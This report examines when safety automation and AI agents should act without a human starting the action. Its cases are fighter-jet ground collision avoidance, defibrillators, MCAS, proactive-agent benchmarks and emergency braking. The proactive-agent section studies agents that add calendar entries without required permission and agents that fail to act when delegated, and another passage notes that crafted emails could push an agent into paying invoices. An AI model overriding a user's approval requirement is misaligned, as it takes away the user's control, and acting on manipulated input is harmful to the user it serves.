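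Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli business, gave the latest count in December 2026, saying that Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). Lockheed had given the same numbers in July (The Aviationist, *Lockheed Martin’s Ethos for Seamless, Cross-Platform Autonomy in Future Battlespaces*, 2026). The Air Force had already credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s by 2022, so either saves have become rare or Lockheed's total is out of date.

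Counting saves also takes judgement. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three F-22 incidents described in Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* as saves, but Lockheed counts only one, from June 2020. In that incident, a pilot looking at a display had rolled the jet partly upside down, to 135 degrees, and was diving at about 970 km/h when the system took over. In one of the disputed cases, in 2016, an alert sounded and the pilot recovered without further help. If that was a save, it came from a warning, which an amplify-only design could also give.

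The cases of unconscious pilots are harder to dispute. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* describes two, about six months apart. Even so, an observer may not be able to tell whether the pilot or the machine started the recovery. An instructor who saw a student's F-16 pull out of a dive told Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, that only the cockpit recording settled which one had done it.

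The US Navy has reached a similar conclusion about warnings. Its Super Hornets have had a system that alerts and guides the pilot, but Aviation Week reports that the Navy will begin fitting them with automatic recovery.

### Implanted defibrillators

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator monitors a patient's heartbeat and gives a shock when it detects a rhythm that could kill. Many external defibrillators need a bystander to press a button, but the patient may pass out within seconds with nobody nearby, so the implant has to act on its own. The patient agreed to the implant, perhaps years earlier, but doesn't start or approve any particular shock.

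Some of the shocks are mistakes. *Subcutaneous versus transvenous implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* pools patient data from two randomised trials, PRAETORIAN and ATLAS. Over four years, the risk of a first inappropriate shock was 9.6 per cent for devices with a wire under the skin and 6.3 per cent for those with a wire through a vein into the heart. Early under-the-skin devices often misread other signals as heartbeats. Olde Nordkamp, de Veld and colleagues (2025) write in *Device-Related Complications in Transvenous Versus Subcutaneous Defibrillator Therapy During Long-Term Follow-Up* that better programming and software have since eased this problem.

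*Return‐to‐play in athletes with transvenous and subcutaneous implantable cardiac defibrillator* pools earlier studies and finds a rate of 13 per cent for appropriate shocks and 4 per cent for inappropriate ones. The rate for inappropriate shocks is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2 to 11 per cent. Not every appropriate shock saves a life, because some dangerous rhythms end by themselves.

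Inappropriate shocks from an implanted defibrillator cause significant psychological harm, according to *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies*. Older studies also associated them with a 1.5- to 2-fold increase in mortality, but a more recent analysis of five trials found no such link for inappropriate shocks. If the recent analysis is right, an unneeded shock is painful and frightening but rarely fatal, while failing to deliver a needed one is often fatal. This difference in harm justifies letting the device initiate shocks despite its mistakes.

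### Toyota's Guardian

Toyota has described a system as an amplifier even though it can start actions itself. In *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES*, Pratt (2019) introduced Guardian, a car safety system the Toyota Research Institute was developing, as "amplifying, rather than replacing human ability". Pratt contrasted it with Chauffeur, the institute's project for self-driving cars.

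Guardian's method, blended envelope control, comes from fighter jets. The pilot signals intent with the stick, and a computer translates it into commands for the control surfaces thousands of times a second, keeping the aircraft stable and within a set of safe states called the envelope. In a car, the driver's inputs mostly go through unchanged, but near the edge of the envelope the machine begins to nudge the car back, with no single moment when control switches. Toyota acknowledges that this is much harder on the road, because a car's envelope depends on everything around it and what might happen next, as well as on the car's own dynamics.

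Guardian can amplify a driver's action, for example by making a turn through a line of cones more precise. But Pratt said that the driver never clips a cone "no matter what input you give", so the system must sometimes replace the driver's input.

In Pratt's other examples, Guardian goes further than strengthening what the driver is already doing. In one demonstration, a vehicle emerged from behind parked cars, too close to avoid by braking alone. Guardian alerted the driver, steered into the next lane and then returned. In another, which the institute reconstructed from a real crash on a Californian motorway, Guardian's best option was to accelerate away from the other vehicles. Pratt said that Guardian "decides to employ a corrective response", but that it does so in coordination with the driver's input.

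Guardian is therefore an autonomous intervention system that also amplifies the driver's actions in its milder interventions. Toyota even planned to use it as a check on self-driving software, where there would be no human action to amplify. The company's description makes more sense as a claim that the driver keeps driving throughout. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *As Early Autonomy Questions Roil the Industry, Toyota Hews to Driver-Enhancement Philosophy*, Ryan Eustice of the institute argues that Guardian doesn't fit the car industry's standard levels of automation, because those levels are about relieving the driver of work. This distinguishes Guardian from Chauffeur, but the driver still doesn't start an emergency lane change.

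### Correcting a driver without seeming to take over

Lidard and colleagues at Princeton and the Toyota Research Institute have since tested whether such corrections can leave drivers feeling in control. For *Safety with Agency* (2025), they built a safety filter for a racing simulator. The filter changes the driver's steering, throttle or braking when these would lead to a crash or take the car off the track.

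The filter works from a safety score. Let m(x) be the car's margin of safety in its current state x, which is negative once the car has left the track or hit something. The score for an input u is

Q(x, u) = min{ m(x), max Q(x′, u′) },

where x′ is the state that follows and the maximum is over the next inputs u′. In words, Q is the smallest margin the car will ever have if the driver does u now and everything possible is done to stay safe afterwards. The best score available in a state is V(x). If V(x) is negative, no input can prevent a failure.

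A conventional "last-resort" filter leaves the driver alone while V is above zero, then overrides the driver completely when it reaches zero. This allows the most freedom, but the override is abrupt and ignores what the driver was trying to do. The new filter instead looks for the input closest to the driver's that stops safety from falling too fast. In the standard version of this method, V may shrink by no more than a fixed fraction α at each step:

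V(x′) ≥ (1 − α)V(x).

If α is 0.1 and V is 10, for example, an input that lowers V to 9.5 goes through unchanged. The filter replaces an input that would lower V to 7 with the nearest one that keeps V at 9 or more. The driver feels a series of small corrections on the way into a bend, rather than one large correction at the edge of the track.

The team split 83 people into three groups to compare the new filter with a last-resort filter and with no filter. In *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn't Drive You Off the Track*, d'Oleire Uquillas reports that the new filter kept failures near zero, doing at least as well as the last-resort filter. Its drivers also reported feeling more in control and more satisfied than those with the last-resort filter, and they drove more smoothly. Oh and colleagues add that, compared with no filter, their filter improved safety without reducing drivers' sense of agency.

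The results are encouraging, but the study took place in a simulator, where the filter also learned its safety scores, so its reliability on a real track depends on how well those scores carry over. Drivers also felt freer with the new filter than with the last-resort one, even though it intervenes earlier and can rule out inputs that would still have been safe, so feeling in control is not the same as having control. However gentle it feels, the filter is an autonomous intervention system, because it brakes when a driver approaches a hairpin without braking. People may find it harder to object to corrections they barely notice.

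### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing also wanted an automatic correction that pilots would barely notice. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled with its nose high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make it handle more like the older models. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air seemed too steep, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

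In October 2018, that sensor read about 20 degrees too high on Lion Air Flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain brought it back up with a switch on the control column, but MCAS pushed again a few seconds after each correction. It pushed the nose down more than twenty times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, MCAS again forced the nose down, and 157 people died. No pilot had begun any of these nose-down movements. If MCAS could only have strengthened a pilot's own push, the faulty sensors would not have set it off.

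Defenders of autonomous intervention reply that the problem was how Boeing built MCAS, not that a machine could start an action. They point to the lack of redundancy, the weak limits on what the system could do and the failure to tell pilots about it. The first point is very strong, because comparing the two sensors would have revealed the fault on both flights. The second is also strong, because Boeing raised the furthest MCAS could move the stabiliser from a planned 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees and let it repeat the movement. The revised version, which the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in 2020, compares both sensors and shuts off if they disagree. It also acts only once per event, and weakly enough that pilots can counter it by pulling back on the column.

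The point about disclosure is weaker. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and knowing about it might have saved the Lion Air flight. The day before, a crew with an extra pilot in the cockpit had faced the same fault on the same aircraft, cut power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. But Boeing had told airlines about MCAS by the time of the Ethiopian crash. That crew also cut the power, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the stabiliser by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

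The reply largely explains the two crashes. Auto GCAS can command a violent manoeuvre, but it has integrity checks, a visible cue and a pilot override, so the power to start an action doesn't by itself lead to disasters like these. The reply gives less reason to trust the next such machine, because Boeing knew how to compare two sensors and didn't, and the regulator certified the result. A machine that can start actions is safe only if its designers and regulators get such things right. An amplify-only rule would have protected the passengers from this particular failure despite those mistakes.

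MCAS also differs from the cases that best support autonomous intervention, because the pilots were awake and trying to raise the nose. Auto GCAS activates only after a capable pilot would already have acted, and the pilot can stop it. With MCAS, each correction by the crew reset the system, and it activated again. Requiring automation to yield to a human who is clearly resisting would probably have prevented both crashes, but a disoriented pilot might resist a correct recovery as firmly as the Lion Air captain resisted a false one.

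## The case for letting expected benefit decide who acts

Auto GCAS has saved pilots whom an amplify-only design could not have helped, but MCAS caused crashes that an amplify-only rule would probably have prevented. Supporters of mixed initiative conclude that a machine should start an action when the expected benefit to the person exceeds the expected harm, and otherwise wait.

The usual starting point is Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, was responding to the debate between Shneiderman and Maes and wanted to combine their approaches. He thought agents guessed people's goals poorly, paid too little attention to costs and benefits, acted at bad moments and gave people too few ways to guide them. Some of his twelve principles are about making better decisions, for example by estimating the uncertainty about the user's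 goal. Others limit the damage from a bad decision. People should be able to start or stop the service directly, a wrong guess should be easy to dismiss, and when the goal is uncertain, the machine should do less but do it correctly.

His test system, LookOut, worked with Microsoft's email and calendar program, Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. Its classifier had learned from about 500 messages that called for the calendar and 500 that didn't. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save. If it couldn't identify the day, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. It also waited longer before acting on longer messages, because people wanted time to read them.

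### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the user wants the action, given the machine's evidence. Let B be the gain from acting when the user wants the action, and C the loss from acting when they don't, both compared with doing nothing. The expected gain from acting is then

pB − (1 − p)C,

which is positive when

p > C/(C + B).

Suppose an AI agent could send a reply to a client without being told to. A wanted reply saves a little time (B = 1), but an unwanted one causes embarrassment (C = 9). The threshold for p, the probability that the reply is wanted, is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. Sending the reply gains 0.5 on average at p = 0.95 and loses 1 on average at p = 0.8.

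The threshold can also be very low. If failing to give a needed shock were 99 times as bad as giving an unneeded one, an implanted defibrillator should act whenever p exceeds 1 per cent. Horvitz points out that the threshold changes with the situation. Interrupting someone who is concentrating on another task does more harm, which raises C and the threshold. Someone in a hurry loses more by going without help, which raises B and lowers the threshold.

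The formula explains fairly well why both of the stricter positions have good examples. By the time Auto GCAS acts, both B and p are very high. With MCAS, the crew's resistance should have made p very low, but the software didn't take that resistance into account.

### Asking first

A machine can also ask before it acts, which this report calls seeking approval. Let k be the loss from interrupting the user with a question, whatever the answer. If the user always answers correctly, the expected gain from asking is pB − k. Asking is better than doing nothing when p > k/B, and acting without asking is better than asking when p > 1 − k/C.

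In the email example, suppose asking a question reduces the benefit by k = 0.1. The agent should do nothing when p is below 0.1, ask when p is between 0.1 and about 0.99, and send the reply without asking when p is higher. The option to ask therefore raises the threshold for acting alone from 0.9 to about 0.99. As k increases, the range in which asking is best shrinks, and it disappears when k reaches 0.9. Asking is also useless when nobody can answer in time, as with an unconscious pilot.

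The assumption that people answer correctly matters a great deal. If the user approves half of the replies they don't want, asking is better than doing nothing only when p is above about 0.84, instead of 0.1. A design that asks constantly, because its designers expect questions to be little trouble and users to catch mistakes, could therefore do worse than one that does nothing.

The form of the question affects k. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a speech agent that joins group discussions. In one part of the experiment it spoke as soon as it had something to add, and in another it raised a hand and waited for the lead participant's permission. The average rating for "not intrusive" was 3.57 when it spoke at once and 4.70 when it raised a hand, and the rating for not interrupting others rose from 3.83 to 4.57. The version that spoke at once always came first, so some of the improvement may come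 from people getting used to the agent. Still, a raised hand is easy to ignore, as a question must be if k is to stay low.

### When no probability is high enough

An amplify-only design is the special case in which the system never acts unless a person has started the action, however high p is. LookOut could run this way in its manual mode, where it acted only when the user clicked its icon. Users could also have it show a red check mark whenever it would have acted in automatic mode, and they could point at the icon to see the intended action.

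One reason to rule out machine initiative is that the machine may estimate p badly. If the email agent estimates p at 0.95 when the true figure is 0.8, it calculates an expected gain of 0.5 per reply but actually loses 1 on average. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) argue in *Position* that even well-calibrated estimates can mislead, because they cover only the possibilities the machine represents. For example, an agent might predict very accurately which of two flights a user prefers but be unable to represent that the user is about to cancel the trip. Acting early can also hide the mistake, because the user may go along with a flight the agent has already booked, and the booking then counts as a success.

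Kaur and colleagues draw on research about employees who take initiative, and don't conclude that machines should always wait. The research finds that initiative helps most where roles are flexible and people can correct missteps. It does harm in tightly prescribed duties, where a mistake threatens safety or coordination, and when it exceeds a person's authority. Applied to machines, these findings would permit initiative where C is small and reversible, even if p is uncertain.

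Another reason is that C may have no upper limit. Horvitz values every outcome on a scale from 0 to 1, so C cannot exceed 1. This is reasonable for a calendar window that opens at the wrong time, but less so for an agent that could delete a company's only copy of its records. With B fixed at 1, the threshold is 0.99 when C is 99 and 0.999 when C is 999, and it approaches 1 as C grows. But B can also be enormous, so a large C supports an amplify-only design only where people can tolerate inaction, as they can in much office work but not in a jet diving towards the ground.

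Third, someone else may be able to manipulate p. LookOut calculated it from the text of an email, so any sender could raise the estimate by writing a message that sounded like an invitation. This hardly mattered when the result was an open calendar, but if an agent can pay invoices, a sender who pushes p past the threshold can make it pay. A higher threshold gives limited protection, because the sender can write a more convincing invoice. A person's instruction to pay is harder to fake because it doesn't come from the email, although fraudsters do persuade people to start payments.

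The company that makes the agent can also shift the threshold by choosing B and C, and it may profit from an agent that does more. LookOut let users set these values or choose the two thresholds for asking and acting.

Supporters of mixed initiative can reply that all three problems call for a higher threshold or a better estimate, not an absolute rule. In principle they are right, since acting on perfect estimates of p, B and C would never do worse than the rule. But checking that a machine meets a very high threshold takes a lot of evidence. To tell a machine that is right 99.9 per cent of the time from one that is right 99.5 per cent, an auditor has to distinguish one error per thousand cases from five. Checking whether a person started an action is much easier.

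LookOut's red check mark suggests a safe way to get that evidence. A machine could run in manual mode for months and record when it would have acted, and its owner could compare the record with what users did. This would reveal poor estimates in ordinary conditions but less about manipulation, because an attacker has little reason to manipulate the machine until it can act.

### Automation that people switch on, and automation that switches itself on

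Engineers have compared human and system initiative for decades, mostly in simulated cockpits. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Army, calls automation adaptable if the operator decides when to change its level, and adaptive if the system changes the level itself in response to the operator's state or the situation. The review notes that adaptable automation gives pilots an extra task when they may already have too much to do.

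Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues measured this drawback in two experiments, reported in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. They analysed data from 36 of the 40 students in each experiment. The students did several flight-like tasks at once, keeping a moving circle on a target with a joystick, managing fuel levels and watching gauges for failures. The automation could take over the joystick task.

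In the first experiment, scalp electrodes measured the engagement of half the students, and the system switched the joystick task between manual and automatic to keep it steady. In the second, half the students pressed the space bar when they wanted ten seconds of automation. The other students in each experiment were controls. Each received the same schedule of switches as a partner who wasn't a control, but couldn't influence it.

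Students who used the space bar reported a workload of 73.5 on a standard questionnaire, against 60.5 for their controls, and made larger errors in managing fuel. Students with the brain-triggered system reported 58.6, 20.3 per cent lower than the space-bar group's score, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in task performance. They came from separate experiments, and the ten-second limit may have made the space bar unusually tiresome, so the exact difference in workload is uncertain.

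The controls suggest that most of the relief came from not having to decide. In the first experiment, students whose automation followed someone else's brain signals reported a workload of 63.3, not significantly higher than the 58.6 reported by students whose own signals controlled it. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, similarly found that when people supervised several aircraft, changing the level of automation according to their performance gave no significantly better results than changing it as time passed.

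The case for machine initiative assumes that the machine can detect when someone wants help, but neither experiment shows much benefit from detection. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* cautions that even a credible measurement of an operator doesn't necessarily identify a mental state, predict harm or justify an intervention, and an estimate of p based on brain signals has to do all three.

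The broader evidence is more favorable to adaptive automation. *Teaming with Technology*, a review of a range of studies, concludes that such automation reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance and safety. The results are better when people can see why the system switched and can quickly override it. A switch triggered by a drop in performance can erode trust and make it harder for people to keep their skills if it is opaque or badly timed.

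Bailey's students also made little use of the automation they controlled. Some left it on for up to 40 per cent of the session, but most used it for only about 7 per cent, even though they reported a heavy workload. This is a problem for amplify-only designs, because people don't benefit from help they forget or hesitate to start. The students who used it most tracked the circle worst. Bailey and colleagues think the extra decisions distracted them, but students who were already struggling may have asked for more help.

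### Pricing interruptions for AI agents

Proactive agents have revived Horvitz's question. Companies now sell these agents, which may begin work because of a user's earlier request, an outside event or their own review of what needs doing. An's *When Should the Agent Speak?* surveys research on when always-on assistants, such as those in smart glasses, should step in. It uses a version of Horvitz's rule: intervene only if the expected benefit outweighs the expected downsides of interrupting. An finds that two groups of researchers have worked on this problem but almost never cite each other. From 1999 to 2017, researchers measured the downsides of interruptions carefully but had no machines that could help much. Since 2024, researchers have had capable agents, but each project measures only some of the downsides. One accounts for false alarms, for example, while another accounts for mental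 effort or computing time.

This makes it hard to train an agent to follow the rule. Mobile health programmes can learn when to prompt people by randomising the prompts and measuring a validated outcome soon afterwards. An points out that a general assistant has no such outcome, so developers have no agreed reward to train it on. Whether the user accepts the help is a poor substitute. *AI Assistants Overassist*, which tests language models as tutors, warns that stepping in too early or too often may hinder learning. A student may want a hint (high p) but be better off without it (negative B).

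*When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) keeps an agent's contribution to a group chat fixed, varies only its timing, and compares that timing with participants' own judgements. Earlier tests often assumed that each conversation had a single correct moment to speak.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) introduces a broader test called Proactivity-Gym. Each of its ten scenarios covers seven to ten simulated days of work or everyday life and has three simulated users who want different amounts of control. An agent can prepare material without showing it, suggest an action or carry the action out. The team tested nine models with up to three harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and permissions, for 23 combinations in all.

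Being good at a task evidently doesn't make an agent good at judging whether to do it unasked. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score for finding and doing useful work, 65.1 out of 100, but it chose the level of intervention the user wanted only 52.4 per cent of the time. The other models did so between 39 and 51 per cent of the time. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning from none to the highest setting increased its score for useful work from 50.0 to 58.9, but its agreement with users about intervention rose only from 51.2 to 53.9 per cent.

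Many of the errors were failures to act. When users had told the agent to go ahead by itself, it made no valid attempt in 77 per cent of cases, and even Opus 5 made none in 46 per cent. An amplify-only design is supposed to complete what users start, and an agent that errs this way doesn't do that, though it may look safe.

The team also asked 30 students and professionals to read logs of an agent's behaviour and imagine being its user. In one log, the user is taking a language class and tells the agent to get confirmation before adding any review session to the calendar. The agent asks on day 2 and the user agrees, but on day 4 it adds a session without asking. The slot is free and the session is correct, so the only fault is the missing permission.

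Across the logs, average trust on a five-point scale fell by 1.86 points when an agent stopped respecting the user's wishes about intervention, and rose by only 1.27 points when it started respecting them again. In one log, where the agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, trust fell from 4.43 at the start to 3.43 at the end, although participants rated the last action 4.71 for appropriateness. The averages across logs include agents that kept asking after the user had told them to go ahead, so overstepping doesn't account for all of the loss.

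The threshold formula treats each action separately, so it leaves out this lasting damage unless designers add it to C. If B and C are both 1, the threshold is 0.5. If one overstep makes the user turn down the next ten useful actions, C becomes 11 and the threshold rises to about 0.92. Language models used as judges may miss the damage too. In Proactivity-Gym, they gave Opus 5 an average of 4.72 out of 5 for being understandable and 4.60 for competence, even though it often misjudged how far to go.

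The study is small, and participants read about an agent rather than using one. The agent in the calendar example also broke an explicit instruction, so the drop in trust may be a reaction to disobedience more than to initiative. Other answers suggest that people don't object to initiative as such. When the user had required approval, 68.3 per cent of comparisons favoured an agent that asked but did slightly incomplete work over one that did perfect work without asking. When the user had delegated the task, only 15 per cent of choices favoured the agent that respected the user's wishes but did incomplete work. These results support Horvitz's idea of letting users set the thresholds, preferably task by task. Oh and colleagues describe a developer who lets an agent edit test code freely but wants to review any change to the application.

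Timing made an even larger difference. Participants would accept correct help that competed with what they were doing in only 26.7 per cent of cases, but would accept help prepared overnight in 97.8 per cent, even if they had to correct it in the morning. An agent that prepares a draft overnight has started work by itself, so it isn't amplify-only. But it interrupts nobody, and if the draft is kept separate from the user's own files, the user loses little more than the time it takes to delete an unwanted one.

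## Which design makes fewer errors

An AI that waits for a person to act will miss some emergencies, while one that can act first will take some unnecessary actions. The number of each kind of error depends on how reliable the person and the machine are, and on whether they tend to make mistakes at the same time.

### A worked example

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 occasions are emergencies. In this invented example, a person starts the right action in 80 per cent of the emergencies and starts it needlessly on 0.1 per cent of the other occasions. A machine detects 95 per cent of the emergencies and gives a false alarm on 0.2 per cent of the other occasions. Suppose also that the person and the machine err independently.

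If a human must start the action and the machine must confirm it, the action happens in 0.8 × 0.95, or 76 per cent, of emergencies, which is 7.6 of the 10. On each of the other 9,990 occasions, the chance of a false action is 0.001 × 0.002, or two in a million, which gives about 0.02 false actions in total. A machine that acts alone responds to 9.5 of the 10 emergencies but takes about 20 false actions.

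| Who must act | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | False actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 8 | 2 | about 10 |
| Person and machine both | 7.6 | 2.4 | about 0.02 |
| Machine alone | 9.5 | 0.5 | about 20 |
| Either one | 9.9 | 0.1 | about 30 |

The last row is the closest to a car with automatic emergency braking, because the driver still has a brake pedal.

The joint design makes about 2.4 errors, compared with 20.5 for the machine alone, so it is much better if all errors count equally, which they rarely do. Switching from the joint design to the machine alone catches 1.9 more emergencies but adds about 20 false actions, or 10.5 for each extra emergency caught. The switch is worthwhile only if a miss does more than 10.5 times as much harm as a false action. The same comparison of harms sets Horvitz's threshold for acting. A crash is probably more than ten times as bad as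 needless braking, but a false action can also be catastrophic, as MCAS showed.

Requiring a person to start each action also lets designers use a detector that gives too many false alarms to act alone. Suppose they make the machine more sensitive, so that it detects 99 per cent of emergencies but gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of other occasions. Acting alone, it would take about 500 false actions. The joint design would take about 0.5 and catch 7.9 emergencies. No detector can raise the number caught above 8, because the person starts the action in only 8 emergencies.

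These results depend heavily on the optimistic assumption that the person's and the machine's errors are independent. A plastic bag blowing across a road at dusk may look like an animal to both the driver and the car's camera. If the machine makes the same mistake in half of the person's ten false starts, the joint design takes about 5 false actions instead of 0.02, or 250 times as many. This can happen even though the person is no less accurate and the machine's overall false alarm rate need not have changed.

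Shared misses matter too, but they hurt a different design, the one in which either the person or the machine may act. If the machine misses only emergencies that the person also misses, that design drops from 9.9 catches to 9.5, because a backup is less useful when it misses the same emergencies as the person. The joint design improves slightly, from 7.6 catches to 8.

The arithmetic assumes that an action happens only if the machine agrees. This fits some forms of completion, but in amplification the human's own action goes ahead whether or not the machine amplifies it. A driver with brake assist would brake in 8 of the 10 emergencies, and the machine would strengthen 7.6 of those stops. In the other 0.4, the car would still slow down, but less. The driver's ten needless presses would also slow the car, but hardly any would become emergency stops.

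If the machine fails to complete an action that a person started, the action may have no effect at all, because the person was relying on the machine for the rest. For example, a rescuer can press the button on a defibrillator but can't supply the current by hand.

### Brake assist on a test track

Few drivers press the brake pedal hard and fast enough to trigger brake assist. In a study for NHTSA, *Human Performance Evaluation of Light Vehicle Brake Assist Systems*, Fitch, Blanco and colleagues (2010) had 64 people drive a Mercedes-Benz or a Volvo along a closed track at 72 km/h. An inflatable barricade then blocked the road without warning. Eleven drivers stopped for it, and none of them triggered brake assist. When the drivers met the barricade again and knew it was coming, three triggered the system. After the experimenters demonstrated a hard stop and had the drivers practise it, 18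 of the 64 (28 per cent) triggered brake assist.

The team compared stops by 13 drivers who had made hard stops both with brake assist active and with it disabled. Their stops were on average 1.43 feet (44 cm) shorter with the system active. The standard error was 1.19 feet, so the true average could plausibly range from a slightly longer stop to one about 4 feet shorter. Two drivers' stops were more than 10 feet shorter with the system active.

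A test without human drivers helps explain the small average. The team used a mechanical controller to press the Mercedes pedal consistently. Brake assist shortened the stop by 20.2 feet when the press was close to the level that triggers it, and by 0.1 feet when the controller pressed as hard as it could. The demonstration had just taught the drivers to press harder, so the 1.43 feet may understate what an untrained driver would gain from triggering the system. But judging by the surprise barricade test, few untrained drivers would trigger it.

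Designers set the threshold high because drivers press the brake at every red light, so a press alone is weak evidence of an emergency. In the worked example, by contrast, the person started the action on only 0.1 per cent of ordinary occasions. Both cars in the study were early models, from 2006 and 2007, so later versions may respond more readily.

Even a perfect amplifier can't recover the time before the driver reacts. At 72 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to begin braking has already travelled 30 metres, so a gain of 44 cm is very small by comparison. NHTSA found that many drivers in rear-end crashes had braked only partly or not at all, according to Automotive Fleet. Fitch and colleagues concluded that systems that don't rely completely on the driver may be safer.

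### Both kinds of help in the same cars

Amplification did better in a field study of cars with sensors that monitored the road. *Field Study of Light-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2018) followed 1,021 Cadillacs for a year, over nearly 12 million miles (19 million km) of ordinary driving. Each car had both automatic emergency braking and a form of dynamic brake support, which acted only after the driver pressed the pedal quickly.

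Automatic braking alone accounted for 78 per cent of the activations, dynamic brake support alone for 21 per cent, and both together for the remaining 1 per cent. More than half of the activations happened at 16 km/h or less and lasted no longer than 0.08 seconds, which a driver might not feel. The team therefore concentrated on activations at higher speeds that lasted at least 0.16 seconds.

In these more serious cases, dynamic brake support alone accounted for 52 per cent of the reduction in speed, and automatic braking alone for 28 per cent. The other 19 per cent came from ten events in which both systems acted. The cars slowed by 26 km/h on average in those ten events, compared with about 4 km/h when only dynamic brake support acted and less than 1 km/h when only automatic braking did.

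This doesn't show that the amplifier prevented more harm. Dynamic brake support works only when the driver is already braking hard, so the driver must have produced some of the reduction. The balance also changes if the measure is how fast the car was closing on the vehicle ahead, which matters more in a collision. On that measure, automatic braking contributed 48 per cent and dynamic brake support 41 per cent. Automatic braking in these 2015 cars was also mostly light. Flannagan and colleagues take the results as a reason to offer the two systems together, which seems right because each helps drivers the other can't.

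The study provides weaker evidence about crashes. Among a larger set of the same models, cars with the two systems had 17 per cent fewer severe crashes than cars without them, but only 11 per cent fewer severe frontal crashes. Braking systems should mainly prevent frontal crashes, so the larger difference in severe crashes overall suggests that some of it came from the drivers or from other equipment.

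### What automatic emergency braking prevents

Much larger crash studies now exist for automatic emergency braking. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which NHTSA and carmakers share data, linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 US states. It compares crashes that the system might prevent with crashes that it couldn't affect. If cars without the system run into the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 unrelated crashes, and cars with it do so 51 times, the estimated reduction is 49 per cent, regardless of which group drives more. PARTS then adjusts for differences such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

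Cars with automatic emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49.1 per cent less often, according to PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). The reduction was 55.3 per cent for crashes with at least a moderate injury and 41.8 per cent for those with a serious or fatal one. PARTS suggests that the most severe crashes often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems were not designed to handle. For all such front-to-rear crashes, the reduction was 45.5 per cent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 51.6 per cent in those from 2021 to 2023.

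Systems that detect pedestrians had a much smaller effect, reducing injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 8.5 per cent (confidence interval 3.6 to 13.2 per cent).

Only part of the 49.1 per cent is due to a machine starting the action. Every car in the study with automatic braking also had a forward collision warning, and some drivers will have braked in response to the warning before the car braked itself. PARTS also couldn't tell whether a system was switched on at the time of a crash, which probably makes the estimate too low.

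Automatic emergency braking performs better on a test track than on the road. AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking* reports that in tests at up to 35 mph (56 km/h), 2024 models avoided every forward collision, while 2017 and 2018 models avoided 51 per cent. Roads are harder because they have bends, ice and faster traffic. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) examined about 495,000 rear-end crashes. Cars with automatic braking made up an unusually large share of the striking vehicles on curves, on wintry surfaces and when the driver was older.

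PARTS treats these patterns as leads for further research rather than as measurements of how well the systems work. If the systems do work less well in these conditions, they fail in some of the same situations as drivers, who also find ice and bends difficult. This overlap needn't come from poor detection, since a car on ice may detect the vehicle ahead in good time and still be unable to stop.

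### Braking for nothing

False braking is harder to count, because a driver who feels a brief jolt usually has no reason to report it. Most of the evidence comes from complaints, investigations and recalls. Claims Journal (2019) reported that more than 840 Nissan Rogue drivers had complained of automatic braking with nothing ahead, and that regulators knew of 14 crashes and five injuries. NHTSA has since widened an investigation of inadvertent braking in Hondas to about 295,000 vehicles (S&P Global AutoTechInsight, *NHTSA expands investigation into Honda vehicles over inadvertent automatic emergency braking systems*).

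Trucks have had the same problem. NHTSA began investigating Daimler trucks in 2023, and its *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) moves that investigation to a more advanced stage, an engineering analysis. NHTSA lists 347 incidents, including 24 crashes or fires. Its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists 1,182 complaints from an investigation of Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y that ran from February 2022 to June 2026.

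A recent recall shows the problem persists in new cars. In May 2026, NTD's *Hyundai Recalls 421,000 Cars in US Over Unexpected Brake Activation* reported that Hyundai was recalling 421,078 vehicles from model years 2025 and 2026 because their camera software could apply the brakes unexpectedly. Hyundai had received 376 reports by late April, or about one for every 1,100 vehicles. According to Consumer Reports, these included four injuries and four crashes in which another vehicle hit the Hyundai from behind.

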